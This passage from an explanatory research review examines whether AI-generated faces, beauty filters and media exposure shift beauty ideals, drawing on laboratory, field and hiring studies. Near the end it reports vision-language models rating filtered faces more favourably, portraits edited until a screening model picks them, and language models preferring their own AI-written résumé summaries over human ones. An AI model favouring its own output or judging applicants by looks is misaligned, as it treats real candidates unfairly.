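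Adaptation is also reversible, because ordinary faces and bodies shift the average too. For someone who sees many generated faces online and many real ones at work, the result depends on the mix. Laboratory experiments rarely reproduce this mix, since they show one type of image for a short time.

### Changing which bodies people prefer

The clearest evidence that exposure can shift a preference comes from studies of body size. In *Visual Diet versus Associative Learning as Mechanisms of Change*, Boothroyd, Tovée and Pollet (2012) compared two explanations for why preferred body size differs between societies. The first, which they call visual diet, is that people come to like whatever they see most. The second, associative learning, is that they come to like bodies they see paired with health or status.

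In the first study, 57 women compared pairs of computer-generated bodies of different weights, scoring each pair from 0 (strongly preferring the larger body) to 7 (strongly preferring the thinner one). They then looked at more than 50 pictures of either thin or large women. Some saw fashion models and beauty queens, while others saw underweight or overweight women in plain grey leotards. Immediately afterwards, all the participants repeated the comparison.

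Women who had seen thin bodies preferred thinness more than before, and those who had seen large bodies preferred it less. The pictures explained about 31 per cent of the variation left after other influences, a large effect. Whether the women in the pictures were glamorous made no detectable difference, which the visual diet explanation predicts but associative learning does not. However, the four groups averaged only about 14 women each, so the study could easily have missed an added effect of glamour.

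In a second study, 69 female students saw equal numbers of thin and large bodies, so any effect of visual diet (how often they saw each size) should have cancelled out. Only the thin bodies were glamorous for one group, and only the large bodies for the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their preferences changed. Analysed separately, the group that saw glamorous large bodies and plain thin ones shifted its preferences away from thinness. This is weak evidence of associative learning, because a change within one group is less convincing than a difference between two.

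*Experimental manipulation of muscularity preferences through visual diet and associative learning* (2021), a later study of male bodies, found that seeing less muscular men reduced people's preference for muscle however the men were presented. Seeing very muscular men increased it only when the pictures showed them in a positive light. If faces work the same way, a generator might shift taste further when the attractive people it generates also look rich or successful, which fits Lin and Bi's finding about displays of wealth.

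These results concern a preference, which is much closer to a norm than body satisfaction is. Other experiments found that people's idea of a normal body also changes. In *Independent Aftereffects of Fat and Muscle*, it shifted towards the bodies people had just seen, separately for fat and for muscle. A generator that exaggerated only one of these features could therefore shift what people consider normal for that feature alone.

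Boothroyd and colleagues measured only the average preference, however, so their results can't show whether the norm narrowed as well as shifted. To detect narrowing, researchers would have to ask people which of many bodies they find acceptable and see whether the list gets shorter.

Adaptation to thin or fat bodies may change how pictures look to people without changing how they see themselves. Hummel, Rudolf and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Adaptation to Thin and Fat Bodies Transfers across Identity*, had women compare distorted pictures of their own bodies with their actual shape. Looking at thin or fat strangers beforehand biased these judgements about as much as looking at thin or fat versions of themselves. But *Body Size Adaptation Alters Perception of Test Stimuli, Not Internal Body Image* concludes that adaptation affects how people perceive the pictures they are judging and leaves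 their inner image of their own body unchanged. *Mirror exposure following visual body-size adaptation does not affect own body image* (2023) likewise found no effect on that inner image when people looked in a mirror after adapting. Adaptation is therefore more likely to explain changes in what people consider normal than why they feel bad about themselves.

### How long adaptation lasts

An effect that fades within seconds is unlikely to influence the next round of preference data. *Visual adaptation and face perception* notes that a few seconds of viewing can produce a strong aftereffect that fades much as simpler visual illusions do. Burton, Jeffery and colleagues (2016) found that the aftereffect for facial expressions decayed exponentially but was still measurable after 32 seconds (*Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*).

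Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a beauty filter in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*. They used Photoshop to blur or sharpen the skin in photographs of 30 celebrities, leaving the eyes, mouth and hair unchanged. Each participant saw heavily blurred, heavily sharpened or unaltered faces for two to four seconds at a time. They then had to pick the original from two pictures, the other being a slightly blurred or sharpened version.

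People generally thought the sharper picture was the original. But those who had just seen blurred faces chose a slightly blurred picture as the original 17 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those who had seen sharpened faces. In a separate experiment with a five-minute break, the figures were 28 and 13 per cent. The effect also extended to celebrities whose altered pictures the participants had not seen, as one would expect if exposure changed people's general sense of how skin looks.

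These findings have several limitations. Each experiment had only 48 participants in three groups. After five minutes, the blurred group differed reliably from the sharpened group but not from people who had seen unaltered faces. After a three-second break, the overall effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), perhaps because that version was more monotonous. Upside-down faces also produced adaptation, so the cause may be a general adjustment to blur. Buerling and colleagues found no substantial evidence that people stored the filtered look in their memory of faces. Participants also judged which picture was genuine, not which was more beautiful.

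Changes to the layout of a face last longer:

| What the researchers altered or measured | Longest delay with a reported effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | 32 seconds | Burton and colleagues |
| Direction of gaze | about 6 minutes | *Face Adaptation Effects* |
| Brightness or contrast of the face | 5 minutes | Buerling and colleagues |
| Blurred or sharpened skin | 5 minutes | Buerling and colleagues |
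| Distance between eyes and mouth | 1 week | *Face Adaptation Effects* |
| Preferred body size | tested immediately only | Boothroyd and colleagues |

These are the longest delays the experiments tested successfully, so some effects may last longer. *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* also reports an aftereffect seven days later. However, the experiments on the distance between eyes and mouth used extreme distortions of famous faces. Beauty filters usually change the shape of features much less, and most faces in a social media feed belong to people whom the viewer knows less well than a film star.

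In 2013, *Face Adaptation Effects* found no study that had tested whether a change in attractiveness judgements survived a delay. It called the lack of such research on several kinds of facial information an "immense gap". The week-long results make a lasting effect on attractiveness judgements plausible, but they concern how a known face normally looks rather than how people want a face to look.

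Repeated exposure might matter more than any single session. *Face Adaptation Effects* reports that the aftereffect grows with the logarithm of viewing time. If that held outside the laboratory, going from one minute to two would add as much as going from one hour to two, and heavy users of social media would differ from moderate users by less than their hours online suggest. Nobody has shown that the rule extends to months of scrolling, and hour-long experiments can't test whether it does.

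### Who took part, and what they may have guessed

Most participants were young women in Western countries. Boothroyd and colleagues recruited women from a British university and an online forum, and Buerling and colleagues tested mainly female students in Hamburg. Tian's team included a wider range of ages, but only people living in the United States. Gulati and colleagues used a much more varied set of faces and found the halo effect even when raters and faces differed in ethnicity. This is evidence that the halo effect is widespread, but it provides little evidence on whether exposure shifts ideals equally everywhere.

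People also differ in how far they adapt. *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body* describes earlier experiments in which seeing round bodies had less effect on people who were dissatisfied with their own bodies or had strongly internalised Western ideals. If that is typical, more varied pictures may be least helpful to the people most affected by a narrow norm. But participants saw the exposure picture again for six seconds before every judgement, so the results may reflect only a brief visual effect.

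Participants who guess an experiment's purpose can distort some measures more than others. A woman who answers questions about her body just after looking at influencers in bikinis can probably see the connection, and may report the dissatisfaction she thinks the researchers expect. Tian's team tried to prevent this by describing its experiment as one about social media, mood and well-being. The team also published its hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient outcome afterwards but doesn't stop participants from guessing the purpose.

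Boothroyd and colleagues gave the same preference test immediately before and after showing the pictures, which could also have made the study's purpose obvious. The results from the pictures of women in plain grey leotards are somewhat reassuring. A participant trying to be helpful might guess that glamorous thin models should make her prefer thinness, but she would be less likely to guess the same about very underweight women in leotards.

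Experiments on filtered skin rely less on people's reports of their feelings, because participants only choose between two pictures. Votes on generated images work the same way, so researchers could use them to test for lasting effects of exposure without mentioning beauty.

### Labels and disclosure laws

Viewers may not notice when they are comparing themselves with people who don't exist, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance* (2026), all groups of participants struggled to tell AI-generated pictures of orthodontic results from real ones and rated the generated ones as more attractive.

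However, Dolan cites a 2022 review which concluded that simple disclaimers on retouched photographs do not reliably protect women's satisfaction with their bodies. Fuller disclosure had better results in an experiment that showed young women an enhanced Instagram photograph next to the unaltered original, with a disclaimer. This reduced both their adoption of thin ideals and their acceptance of cosmetic surgery for social reasons. The experiment did not separate the effect of the disclaimer from that of the original photograph, but the poor results for disclaimers alone suggest that the photograph accounted for most of the benefit.

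The best available clue about generated people comes from the 2023 experiment that told participants when an influencer was computer-generated. She still made them more anxious about their appearance than the control images did, though less anxious than the human influencer did. Knowing that she was artificial might have reduced their anxiety, but the two influencers also differed as individuals. A proper trial would show all participants the same generated pictures and tell only half of them that the pictures were generated.

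Labels probably have limited effect. AlphaGalileo's *Girls as young as nine know influencer culture is fake* reports that girls in University of Surrey school workshops knew influencers' images were unrealistic but still felt drawn to them. Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that she had seen girls as young as 12 ask how to get the bodies of AI-generated people. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) quotes her as saying that "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality".

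Adaptation may not depend on believing that a picture is real. Buerling and colleagues blurred and sharpened celebrities' faces so that they looked obviously altered, and told participants to judge from their memory of each celebrity and ignore the pictures in the experiment. The exposure still influenced their choices. A label that corrects a false belief about a picture's origin may therefore not prevent adaptation, because the viewer still sees the same picture.

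Several governments nevertheless require labels. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs that have been edited to make a model's figure thinner or thicker. Its 2023 law on influencers extends this rule to altered faces in promotional posts and requires a separate notice for faces and bodies made with AI. Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertising, including influencers' paid posts, in which retouching changes a person's body shape, size or skin.

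New York's law on "synthetic performers", in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they know an advertisement contains an AI-generated person. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. It is less clear whether this covers a generated fashion model who resembles nobody in particular. The Act also requires developers to mark generated images in a form that computers can detect. These marks do little for viewers but could help other developers keep such images out of training data.

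All these laws rely on some form of notice, and none requires advertisers to show the original photograph. In trials, this kind of label has done poorly at protecting body image. A notice may still be worthwhile as consumer information, but it has to be visible. When a Guess advertisement with an AI-generated model appeared in American *Vogue* in August 2025, the disclosure was a small line of text at the edge of the page.

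The better-performing design, which shows the original photograph beside the retouched one, is hard to extend to advertisements with wholly AI-generated models because there is no original to show.

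## Field studies of whether media changes beauty ideals

Exposure effects in the laboratory last from a few seconds to about a week, while a beauty norm lasts for years. To learn whether pictures can change a norm, researchers have to follow whole communities, preferably ones that a new medium has just reached. Nobody has done this for image generators. The closest evidence comes from television, fashion photography and cosmetic surgery.

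### Fiji before and after television

Broadcast television reached Nadroga, a province of Fiji, in mid-1995. People there traditionally admired large, robust bodies and encouraged hearty appetites. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Anne Becker and her colleagues surveyed 63 girls at two secondary schools within a month of television's arrival, then surveyed 65 girls in the same grades in 1998. The average age in both groups was about 17.

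The girls completed a 26-question test of eating attitudes, on which a score above 20 is a warning sign. The share scoring above 20 rose from 12.7 per cent (8 girls) in 1995 to 29.2 per cent (19 girls) in 1998. No girl reported making herself vomit to control her weight in 1995, but seven did in 1998. Binge eating did not increase. In 1998, 74 per cent said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time, but the team had not asked about this in 1995.

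Becker's team also interviewed 30 of the girls in 1998, and 77 per cent of them said television had influenced their own body image. Many wanted to look like characters in American dramas. But 40 per cent also connected losing weight with better job prospects or being more useful at home, so thinness may have appealed partly because the girls associated it with a whole way of life.

The two groups came from the same schools and had similar average weights for their height, so differences in schooling or body size are unlikely explanations. Wealth is harder to rule out because the researchers did not measure family income, and Becker describes those years as a time of rapid social and economic transition. Girls with a television at home had about 3.5 times the odds of a high score, but owning a television may also indicate a wealthier family. After adjustment for the survey year, the link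 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The study also had no comparison province without television.

The test measured attitudes to eating, and nobody asked the girls to judge other women's bodies. The evidence for a changed ideal therefore comes from the interviews.

In a 2007 survey of more than 500 Fijian schoolgirls, at least four in ten said they had purged to manage their weight. According to Society for Science's *The media's dangerous influence on body image*, girls with no direct exposure to Western media could still pick up its influence from friends. If ideals spread this way, comparing viewers with non-viewers in one community will underestimate the media's effect, because the non-viewers change too.

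### Nicaraguan villages with unequal access to television

The Caribbean coast of Nicaragua offered a better comparison, because electricity was reaching its villages one at a time. Neighbouring communities lived mostly from farming and fishing and had no magazines and very little internet access. Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues, in *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*, tested 299 people aged 15 to 79 in seven villages, where average viewing ranged from 0.4 to 15.4 hours a week. (Lynda Boothroyd also led the laboratory study of "visual diet".)

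Each person rated 50 photographs of women from 1 to 5. The women wore plain grey leotards, their faces were obscured, and their body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ranged from 11 to 42. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings and took the BMI at its peak as that person's ideal.

People who watched more television preferred thinner women with smaller waists relative to their hips. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and schooling, the relationship was

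change in preferred BMI = −0.71 × ln(hours watched in the past week)

By this formula, someone who watches 4 hours a week prefers a BMI about one point lower than someone who watches 1 hour, and the difference between 5 and 20 hours is the same. Four more years of schooling were associated with about the same difference in preferred BMI as a fourfold increase in viewing. Adding schooling to the model reduced the television effect by about a quarter. Income and hours since the last meal had no clear relationship with preferred BMI, so the researchers left them out of the final model.

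One village fits the pattern poorly. Its people had had mains electricity for six years and watched about 12 hours of television a week, yet they preferred women's bodies as large as those preferred in a nearby village with almost no television. Boothroyd and colleagues attribute this to ethnicity, because the village with little television included some Mestizos (Spanish speakers of mainly European ancestry), who tend to prefer slimmer women.

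Hours since the last meal is a crude measure of diet. Jucker, Thornborrow and colleagues (2017) had earlier measured diet in much more detail in *Nutritional status and the influence of TV consumption*. They asked 112 people in three of these villages how often they ate each of 21 common foods and drinks, whether they went through hungry periods, and what they earned and owned.

| | Village A | Village B | Village C |
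|---|---|---|---|
| Television (hours a week) | 15.4 | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| Diet score (higher is better) | 75 | 64 | 63 |
| Yearly earnings (US dollars) | 1,594 | 1,473 | 710 |
| Years of schooling | 9.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Preferred BMI | 25.2 | 27.0 | 29.2 |

Villages B and C had equally poor diets but very different amounts of television, and the village with more television preferred thinner women. When Jucker and colleagues modelled individual preferences, none of the food measures was a likely predictor, although food might still matter because villages A and B had similar viewing but different diets and different ideals. The probability that television lowered the preferred BMI was about 95 per cent in a model with eight predictors and 90 per cent in one with 14. The probability of an effect for earnings was about 92 per cent in both, so this study can't separate the effects of television and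 earnings very well.

Most of this work used photographs of White European women, and villagers might have different ideals for women who look like their neighbours. Thornborrow, Jucker and colleagues had men from the area design an ideal woman with avatar software, and those who watched more Western media created a more Western shape. *Sociocultural drivers of body image and eating disorder risk* used the same approach with women. Some findings among rural women suggest that media may affect the ideal shape more than the ideal size, according to the review *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities*.

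If people who watch more television prefer thinner women, it may be because those who already like thin women watch more. Boothroyd and colleagues addressed this with a small experiment in two villages with little television, analysing data from 71 people. They assigned participants to look at photographs of either thin or plus-size fashion models for about 15 minutes, then asked them to adjust a computer-generated figure to their ideal. The ideal of the group that saw plus-size models was about 1.8 BMI points heavier than the other group's. This shows that such pictures can change preferences in a population that seldom sees them, though the researchers tested people only immediately afterwards.

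The village data also contain a hint of narrowing. In places with little media, ratings often stay high for overweight and even obese women, whereas in Western samples they drop for women who are heavier or thinner than a fairly slim ideal. A move from the first pattern to the second would shrink the range of bodies that people find attractive as well as shift its centre. However, Boothroyd and colleagues analysed the peak of each rating curve, not its width.

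### Twenty-five years of fashion models

Where media is already everywhere, researchers can at least track the bodies it shows. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 793,199 records of models' work in runway shows, advertisements, magazine covers and editorials from 2000 to 2024. The records came from two industry websites and included body measurements supplied by the models or their agencies.

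The average female model hardly changed in height, waist or hips, though her bust shrank from about 85 to 82 cm. The spread of sizes roughly doubled, with the standard deviation for hips rising from 2 to 4 cm. But the range covering the middle half of models stayed the same, so nearly all the extra variety came from plus-size models, who made up about 1 per cent of models in 2024.

One per cent can have that effect because the standard deviation is very sensitive to extreme values. If the hip measurements of 100 models have a standard deviation of 2 cm, replacing one model with a woman whose hips are 30 cm larger than the group's average raises it to about 3.6 cm.

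To compare models with the public, the researchers estimated body fat from height and waist. For women, the formula is

estimated body fat (%) = 76 − 20 × height / waist

Female models based in the United States averaged 18.4 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for American women aged 16 to 29. This gap of about 20 percentage points barely changed in two decades. In *Fashion looks more diverse today, but the body ideal hasn't changed*, Louis Boucherie told the Complexity Science Hub that what the industry calls plus-size is much closer to the average American woman.

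Ethnic variety grew far more, with the share of non-White models rising from 13 per cent in 2011 to 44 per cent in 2024. Non-White models had about 4.5 times the odds of being plus-size, so brands often used the same few women to represent both kinds of diversity. The researchers used software to infer gender and ethnicity for 23 per cent of the records, which makes the exact shares less certain. They saw no meaningful broadening of body types among men, for whom there was less data.

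Variety grew in ethnicity and at the edge of the size range, but the typical female body stayed very thin. These are changes in whom the industry hires, and viewers' ideals may have changed more or less. Boucherie and colleagues warn that AI-generated models could amplify these biases, but did not test this.

### What patients ask surgeons for

Requests for cosmetic procedures reflect viewers' own wishes more closely, since patients pay to look a certain way. Evidence that AI images influence these requests comes mainly from surgeons' accounts. In the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *The AI face*, published in September 2026, the surgeon Brian Pinsky says patients have brought inspiration photographs for years, but some are now AI-generated or heavily enhanced, sometimes without the patient knowing. Other patients bring an artificially perfected picture of their own face. These accounts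 show that patients bring such images, but not how often, or whether the same patients would have asked for surgery anyway.

Taritsa, Foppiani and Escobar (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Image Enhancing Filters on Patient Expectations*, tried to measure the effect with 426 responses from an online work platform. People who had used AI enhancement expected more from plastic surgery. They also expected fewer complications and less scarring, though a flattering picture of a face gives no reason to expect either, so they may have been more optimistic about cosmetic surgery to begin with.

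The experimental part was a fairer test. Participants saw either enhanced or ordinary photographs of patients before surgery, then unedited photographs taken afterwards. The surgery seemed somewhat less successful to those who had seen the enhanced photographs, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.151).

Procedure counts offer little support for an AI-driven surge in cosmetic surgery among young people. In the United States, cosmetic operations rose 7 per cent in 2025, according to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Lift Procedures Led Growth as Demand for Restoration Drove Plastic Surgery*. Procedures fell 9 per cent among patients aged 18 to 25 and rose 24 per cent among those aged 66 and over. If filters and generated faces were the main cause of the increase, one would expect growth among young adults, who probably see and use them most.

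By contrast, the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery (AAFPRS, 2026) projected a 19 per cent rise in facial procedures in a survey of its members. Modern Aesthetics' *New AAFPRS Data Reveals Trends Defining Facial Plastic Surgery* (2026) adds that more people under 30 want preventative treatment. The two results can both be true if young adults are having fewer operations and more injections. AAFPRS's *The “Natural Nose” Era Is Driving Continued Demand* (2026) reports that non-surgical treatments make up 80 per cent of all procedures in the academy's survey. Neither organisation's figures show which pictures patients had seen.

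The looks in demand don't closely match the generated ideal either. *The AI face* describes generated faces as having poreless skin, sharp jawlines and tiny, sculpted noses, while the AAFPRS reports a move towards subtle, natural-looking results. This is only weak evidence against an influence, because some patients may regard a filtered face as natural.

### Rival causes

Weight-loss drugs explain some of the recent demand for cosmetic surgery better than AI images do. Rapid weight loss on GLP-1 drugs may leave loose skin and a hollow face. Facial fat grafting, which restores volume, grew 39 per cent in 2025, more than any other procedure the American Society of Plastic Surgeons tracked. Upper-body, arm and thigh lifts each grew by at least 20 per cent. About 82 per cent of the society's surgeons had received consultation requests related to the drugs, although the society says its figures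 don't show that the drugs caused the growth.

The drugs might also change the ideal itself by making thin bodies more common and easier to attain. A shift towards thinness since the drugs became popular would be weak evidence that image generators had an effect, unless researchers could account for who took the drugs.

Cheaper or easier procedures can raise demand even if nobody's taste changes. Plastic Surgery Practice reports that most AAFPRS surgeons say they now see more patients online, both before and after treatment. Many non-surgical treatments also need little recovery time. McGrath (2026), in *What Will "Ugly" Look Like in 50 Years?*, adds that some patients have surgery to stay competitive at work. But easier access could still narrow a norm, because once most people can afford to remove a wrinkle, others may start to expect it of them.

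Fashion also changes direction without new technology. The share of models from Eastern Europe peaked in the early 2000s and then fell, and blonde hair and blue eyes became less common. Diversity campaigns probably contributed to the later rise in non-White and plus-size models. If campaigns widen the range of faces in advertisements while generators narrow it, the overall trend could look flat even though both have an effect.

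### How fast ideals change, and whether they change back

Together, the studies in Fiji, Nicaragua and Argentina suggest that a community's ideals can shift within three to ten years, though none of them measured the pace year by year. The Fijian girls' attitudes to eating changed within three years. In Nicaragua, when the researchers arrived, most of the villages with regular television had had electricity for six to eight years. The average participant in Village B was about 28 when television came, so the apparent effect was not confined to people who had grown up with it. In Argentina's indigenous Qom community, the silhouettes people considered healthy became thinner between 2010 and 2019, according to *Influence of aesthetic beauty models*.

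Images can change much faster when the people who choose them must follow a firm rule. In 2006, Milan Fashion Week banned female models with a BMI below 18.5. Boucherie and colleagues compared Milan with other fashion capitals and found that estimated body fat among its thinnest models (the 10th percentile) rose by about 1.35 percentage points that year. Most of the increase remained in 2010. A 2017 French law that required a medical certificate but set no minimum BMI had no clear effect. With only five cities or groups of cities to compare, the margins of error are less reliable than they look, and the final version, *Cultural evolution of beauty standards* (2026), calls these comparisons descriptive. No one measured whether audiences in Milan came to prefer heavier models.

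Evidence that ideals can change back is limited. Boothroyd and colleagues tested 31 people in one village at least twice between 2014 and 2017. Participants tended to prefer thinner women when they had watched more television, but the result was statistically significant only after the analysis controlled for ethnicity. In 2015 one household in the village had a small solar panel that could run a television and DVD player, but by 2017 the television was no longer used. Preferences then moved towards larger bodies, as one would expect if the effect were reversible.

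However, the change between those years was not quite significant, and the few available DVDs did not typically show very thin women. Fishing had also been poor and the villagers had lost weight, so hunger might explain the change. Many villagers watched television only when visiting other communities, where they would also have met different people.

Applying these findings to image generators requires several assumptions. Television showed stories, advertisements and wealth as well as thin bodies. The researchers in Fiji and Nicaragua finished their fieldwork before generators became common, and they studied bodies, while most of the evidence on generators concerns faces. The fashion records end in 2024 and cover human models.

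Generators also reached people who already saw idealised pictures every day. If the logarithmic relationship in Nicaragua held for them, the same number of extra images would change their ideals much less than those of someone who had seen almost none. But the researchers used a logarithm because viewing hours were unevenly spread, and they did not report testing it against other curves. The Nicaraguan comparison would also be hard to repeat with generated images, because communities that never see them probably differ from the rest in their access to phones, social media and money.

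## Hiring audits and experiments

If employers favour attractive applicants, people benefit from matching the current beauty ideal even if they don't share it. Some will choose or edit their profile photographs to fit that ideal, and developers may later collect those photographs from the web to train image generators.

In a 1994 study, the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle found that workers whom interviewers had rated as plain earned 5 to 10 per cent less than workers of average looks. Good-looking workers earned more than average-looking ones, by a slightly smaller margin. Monk, Esposito and Lee (2021) found that the earnings gap between the least and most attractive Americans was at least as large as the gap between Black and White Americans. Neither result isolates how much employers reward looks, because people who earn more can also spend more on their appearance.

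### Generated faces among job candidates

Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing AI-generated faces changes how people judge real applicants. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses and recruited 570 US adults to assess candidates for a Customer Success Associate job. Each profile had written qualifications and a portrait, but no name or location.

All participants first judged the same four candidates, which gave the researchers a measure of how strict each person was. Each participant then judged 20 more profiles. Twelve of these, the test candidates, had unaltered photographs of real people and were identical for everyone. The other eight had the same text for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of three kinds of portrait: unaltered photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces. The first two of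 the 20 profiles always came from this set of eight, and the other six were mixed in with the test candidates.

Participants rated each candidate's hireability and trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether to advance the candidate to an interview. These were the average results for the twelve test candidates:

| | Group that saw real photographs | Group that saw retouched photographs | Group that saw AI-generated faces |
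|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjustment for each person's strictness, participants in the AI group rated candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than participants who saw real photographs. On average, they advanced about 8.7 of the twelve test candidates instead of 9.3. Retouched photographs had no detectable effect.

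Participants rated candidates with AI-generated portraits slightly higher than the same profiles with real photographs, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 points for trustworthiness. These candidates also advanced slightly more often (84.8 against 82.5 per cent), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The generated portraits therefore seem to have hurt the other candidates' chances of an interview more than they helped the candidates who had them. If the same happens in real hiring, applicants would have a reason to use a generated portrait simply because their competitors do.

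The statistical evidence is moderate. After correction for testing three outcomes, the planned one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.037 for hireability, 0.037 for interviews and 0.011 for trustworthiness. With two-sided tests and the same correction, the first two would be about 0.07, and only trustworthiness would stay below 0.05. The planned model for the interview decisions also didn't give a stable estimate, so the researchers had to use a different one. But all three effects remained when they excluded participants who had given every candidate the same rating.

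### Why the test candidates did worse

The experiment can't show which feature of the generated faces caused the drop. The researchers had chosen these faces for their beauty. In earlier human ratings, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Faces from the highest-rated generator in the team's audit averaged 5.16, so the experiment tested generated faces that were more attractive than typical ones.

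The retouching, by contrast, was very mild. It imitated the one-tap enhancement in Facetune, a popular photo-editing app, by smoothing and brightening the skin without changing the shape of the face. In a calibration test, the app's enhancement raised an automated attractiveness score by only 0.127 points on a five-point scale. No human raters judged the attractiveness of the retouched faces. The beauty filter in the halo-effect experiment described earlier raised human ratings by about 1.4 points, so a stronger filter might well have affected the test candidates too. The result for retouching is therefore poor evidence that generated faces do more harm than edited photographs.

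The two sets of faces also differed in ethnicity. The real set had two White, two Black, two East Asian, one Hispanic and one South Asian person. The generated set came from prompts for two Indians, two Brazilians, a Korean, a German, a Black person and an American. Each set had four men and four women.

Suspicion is another possible cause. In a separate study, people labelled these eight generated faces as AI-generated 79 per cent of the time. Participants who noticed fake portraits among the applications might have become warier of all the candidates, which could explain why the clearest effect was on trustworthiness. But the candidates with generated portraits received slightly higher trustworthiness ratings, which makes this explanation less likely.

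The drop did not clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces either. For trustworthiness, the estimated change with each additional generated face was almost zero. For hireability it was −0.017 points, which would add up to about 0.1 points over six faces but could easily be due to chance. Real candidates who came directly after a generated face did no worse than the others, contrary to what a simple contrast effect between neighbouring faces would predict. Every participant in the AI group had seen two generated faces before the first test candidate, so most of the effect may already have happened by then.

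To separate the effects of beauty and artificiality, researchers could show one group very attractive real people and another group ordinary-looking generated people. They would also need to test more jobs, since looks may matter more in customer-facing roles than in, say, accounting.

This is the most direct evidence that generated faces can affect decisions about real people, but it isn't evidence that a beauty norm changed. Participants weren't asked to rate the test candidates' attractiveness, and the experiment lasted one session.

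### Video interviews and photographs judged by software

Some employers use software for the first assessment of applicants. Retorio, a Munich start-up, originally sold a "video recruiter". Its founders told Munich Startup that a short application video was enough to recognise a person's communication behaviour and important personality traits. In 2021, journalists at the public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting tested the product. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that wearing glasses or changing the background of the video could change the personality assessment. The test is good evidence that irrelevant parts of a picture affected the scores, but glasses and bookshelves are different from facial attractiveness.

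Retorio's website still described the pre-screening of video applications in early 2025, but the company now promotes coaching for sales staff, with measures based on a standard five-trait model of personality. The European Union's AI Act now bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with limited medical and safety exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EPIC*. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* (2026) adds that the European Commission declined to soften the Act's list of banned practices in a November 2025 review. In *The AI Act*, Retorio maintains that its software does not recognise emotions and only checks expressions such as a smile. The ban concerns emotions, so a system could still score applicants' looks without breaking this particular rule.

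General-purpose vision-language models can now judge faces without special training. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open-weight models on the 462 faces from the earlier filter experiment, each with and without the beauty filter. The models had to choose one answer from each of 91 pairs, such as "confident" or "insecure", or "doctor" or "nurse". The researchers varied the order of the answers because models often favour one position.

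The filter significantly changed a model's answers for an average of 84 per cent of the pairs, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 86 per cent). For the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the average was 93 per cent, and the filtered faces nearly always received the good trait more often. Gender bias was also stronger for the filtered faces in five of the seven models.

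These percentages measure how many pairs showed a reliable difference, not how large the difference was. With 462 faces in each version, even a small change can be statistically significant. The filter may also have made people look younger, so attractiveness is not the only possible cause. The researchers gave the models only a face and didn't let them decline to answer. A recruiter's software would normally have a CV as well. Gulati and colleagues could not test commercial models such as GPT-4 because the owners of the face collections forbid it, so the results may not apply to the products that employers buy.

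The photograph seems to matter less consistently when other information is available. Alvero and colleagues considered running their hiring experiment on leading AI models and first ran a small pilot with pictures that plainly did not belong in a job application. The models could identify what the pictures showed when asked directly, but they did not consistently consider them when judging the candidates. The researchers therefore dropped the idea. They treat the pilot as a technical check, so it is only weak evidence that such models ignore faces.

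*PopResume* (2026) suggests that photographs have some influence on how vision-language models score résumés. It tested the models on images of résumés with and without a synthetic profile photograph that matched the applicant's demographic group. It then estimated the direct effect of demographic attributes on the score, meaning the effect that does not operate through qualifications. Adding the photograph noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The study did not measure attractiveness, but image generators tend to make White people more attractive than Black people, so the synthetic photographs may have differed in attractiveness as well as race.

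### Editing a portrait until a model picks it

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) came closer to showing how selection could change the pictures themselves. The researchers started with 100 synthetic pictures of people and had an image editor make each one more appealing while keeping the same person. In one version of the method, a judging model then compared two edited pictures, chose the better job candidate and explained its choice. The editor used the explanation to revise the losing picture, and the process repeated until neither picture had a clear advantage. The researchers did the same with products, houses and hotels.

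Nine vision-language models then chose between the original and edited pictures. The researchers showed the models each pair in both orders to detect choices that depended only on position. Across the four tasks, a single edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and the repeated revisions often added another 10 to 30. Participants in a 154-person experiment also preferred the edited pictures.

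The main changes to job candidates' portraits were formal business clothes and a professional setting, much as a careers office might advise. The researchers did not report that faces became more attractive. It may also be reasonable to favour business clothes, since they suggest that an applicant knows what is expected. However, the method shows that applicants could tune a portrait to a screening model without knowing how the model works. Different ways of editing also led to similar changes, so many applicants who optimised their portraits separately could end up looking alike.

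Cherep and colleagues also tested a defence in which a model evens out irrelevant differences between two pictures before the comparison. Three rounds reduced the advantage of the edited pictures but did not eliminate it.

### Models that prefer AI-written applications

The evidence for a selection loop is stronger in text, because applicants write with the same kinds of models that employers use for screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common and had language models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only those two.

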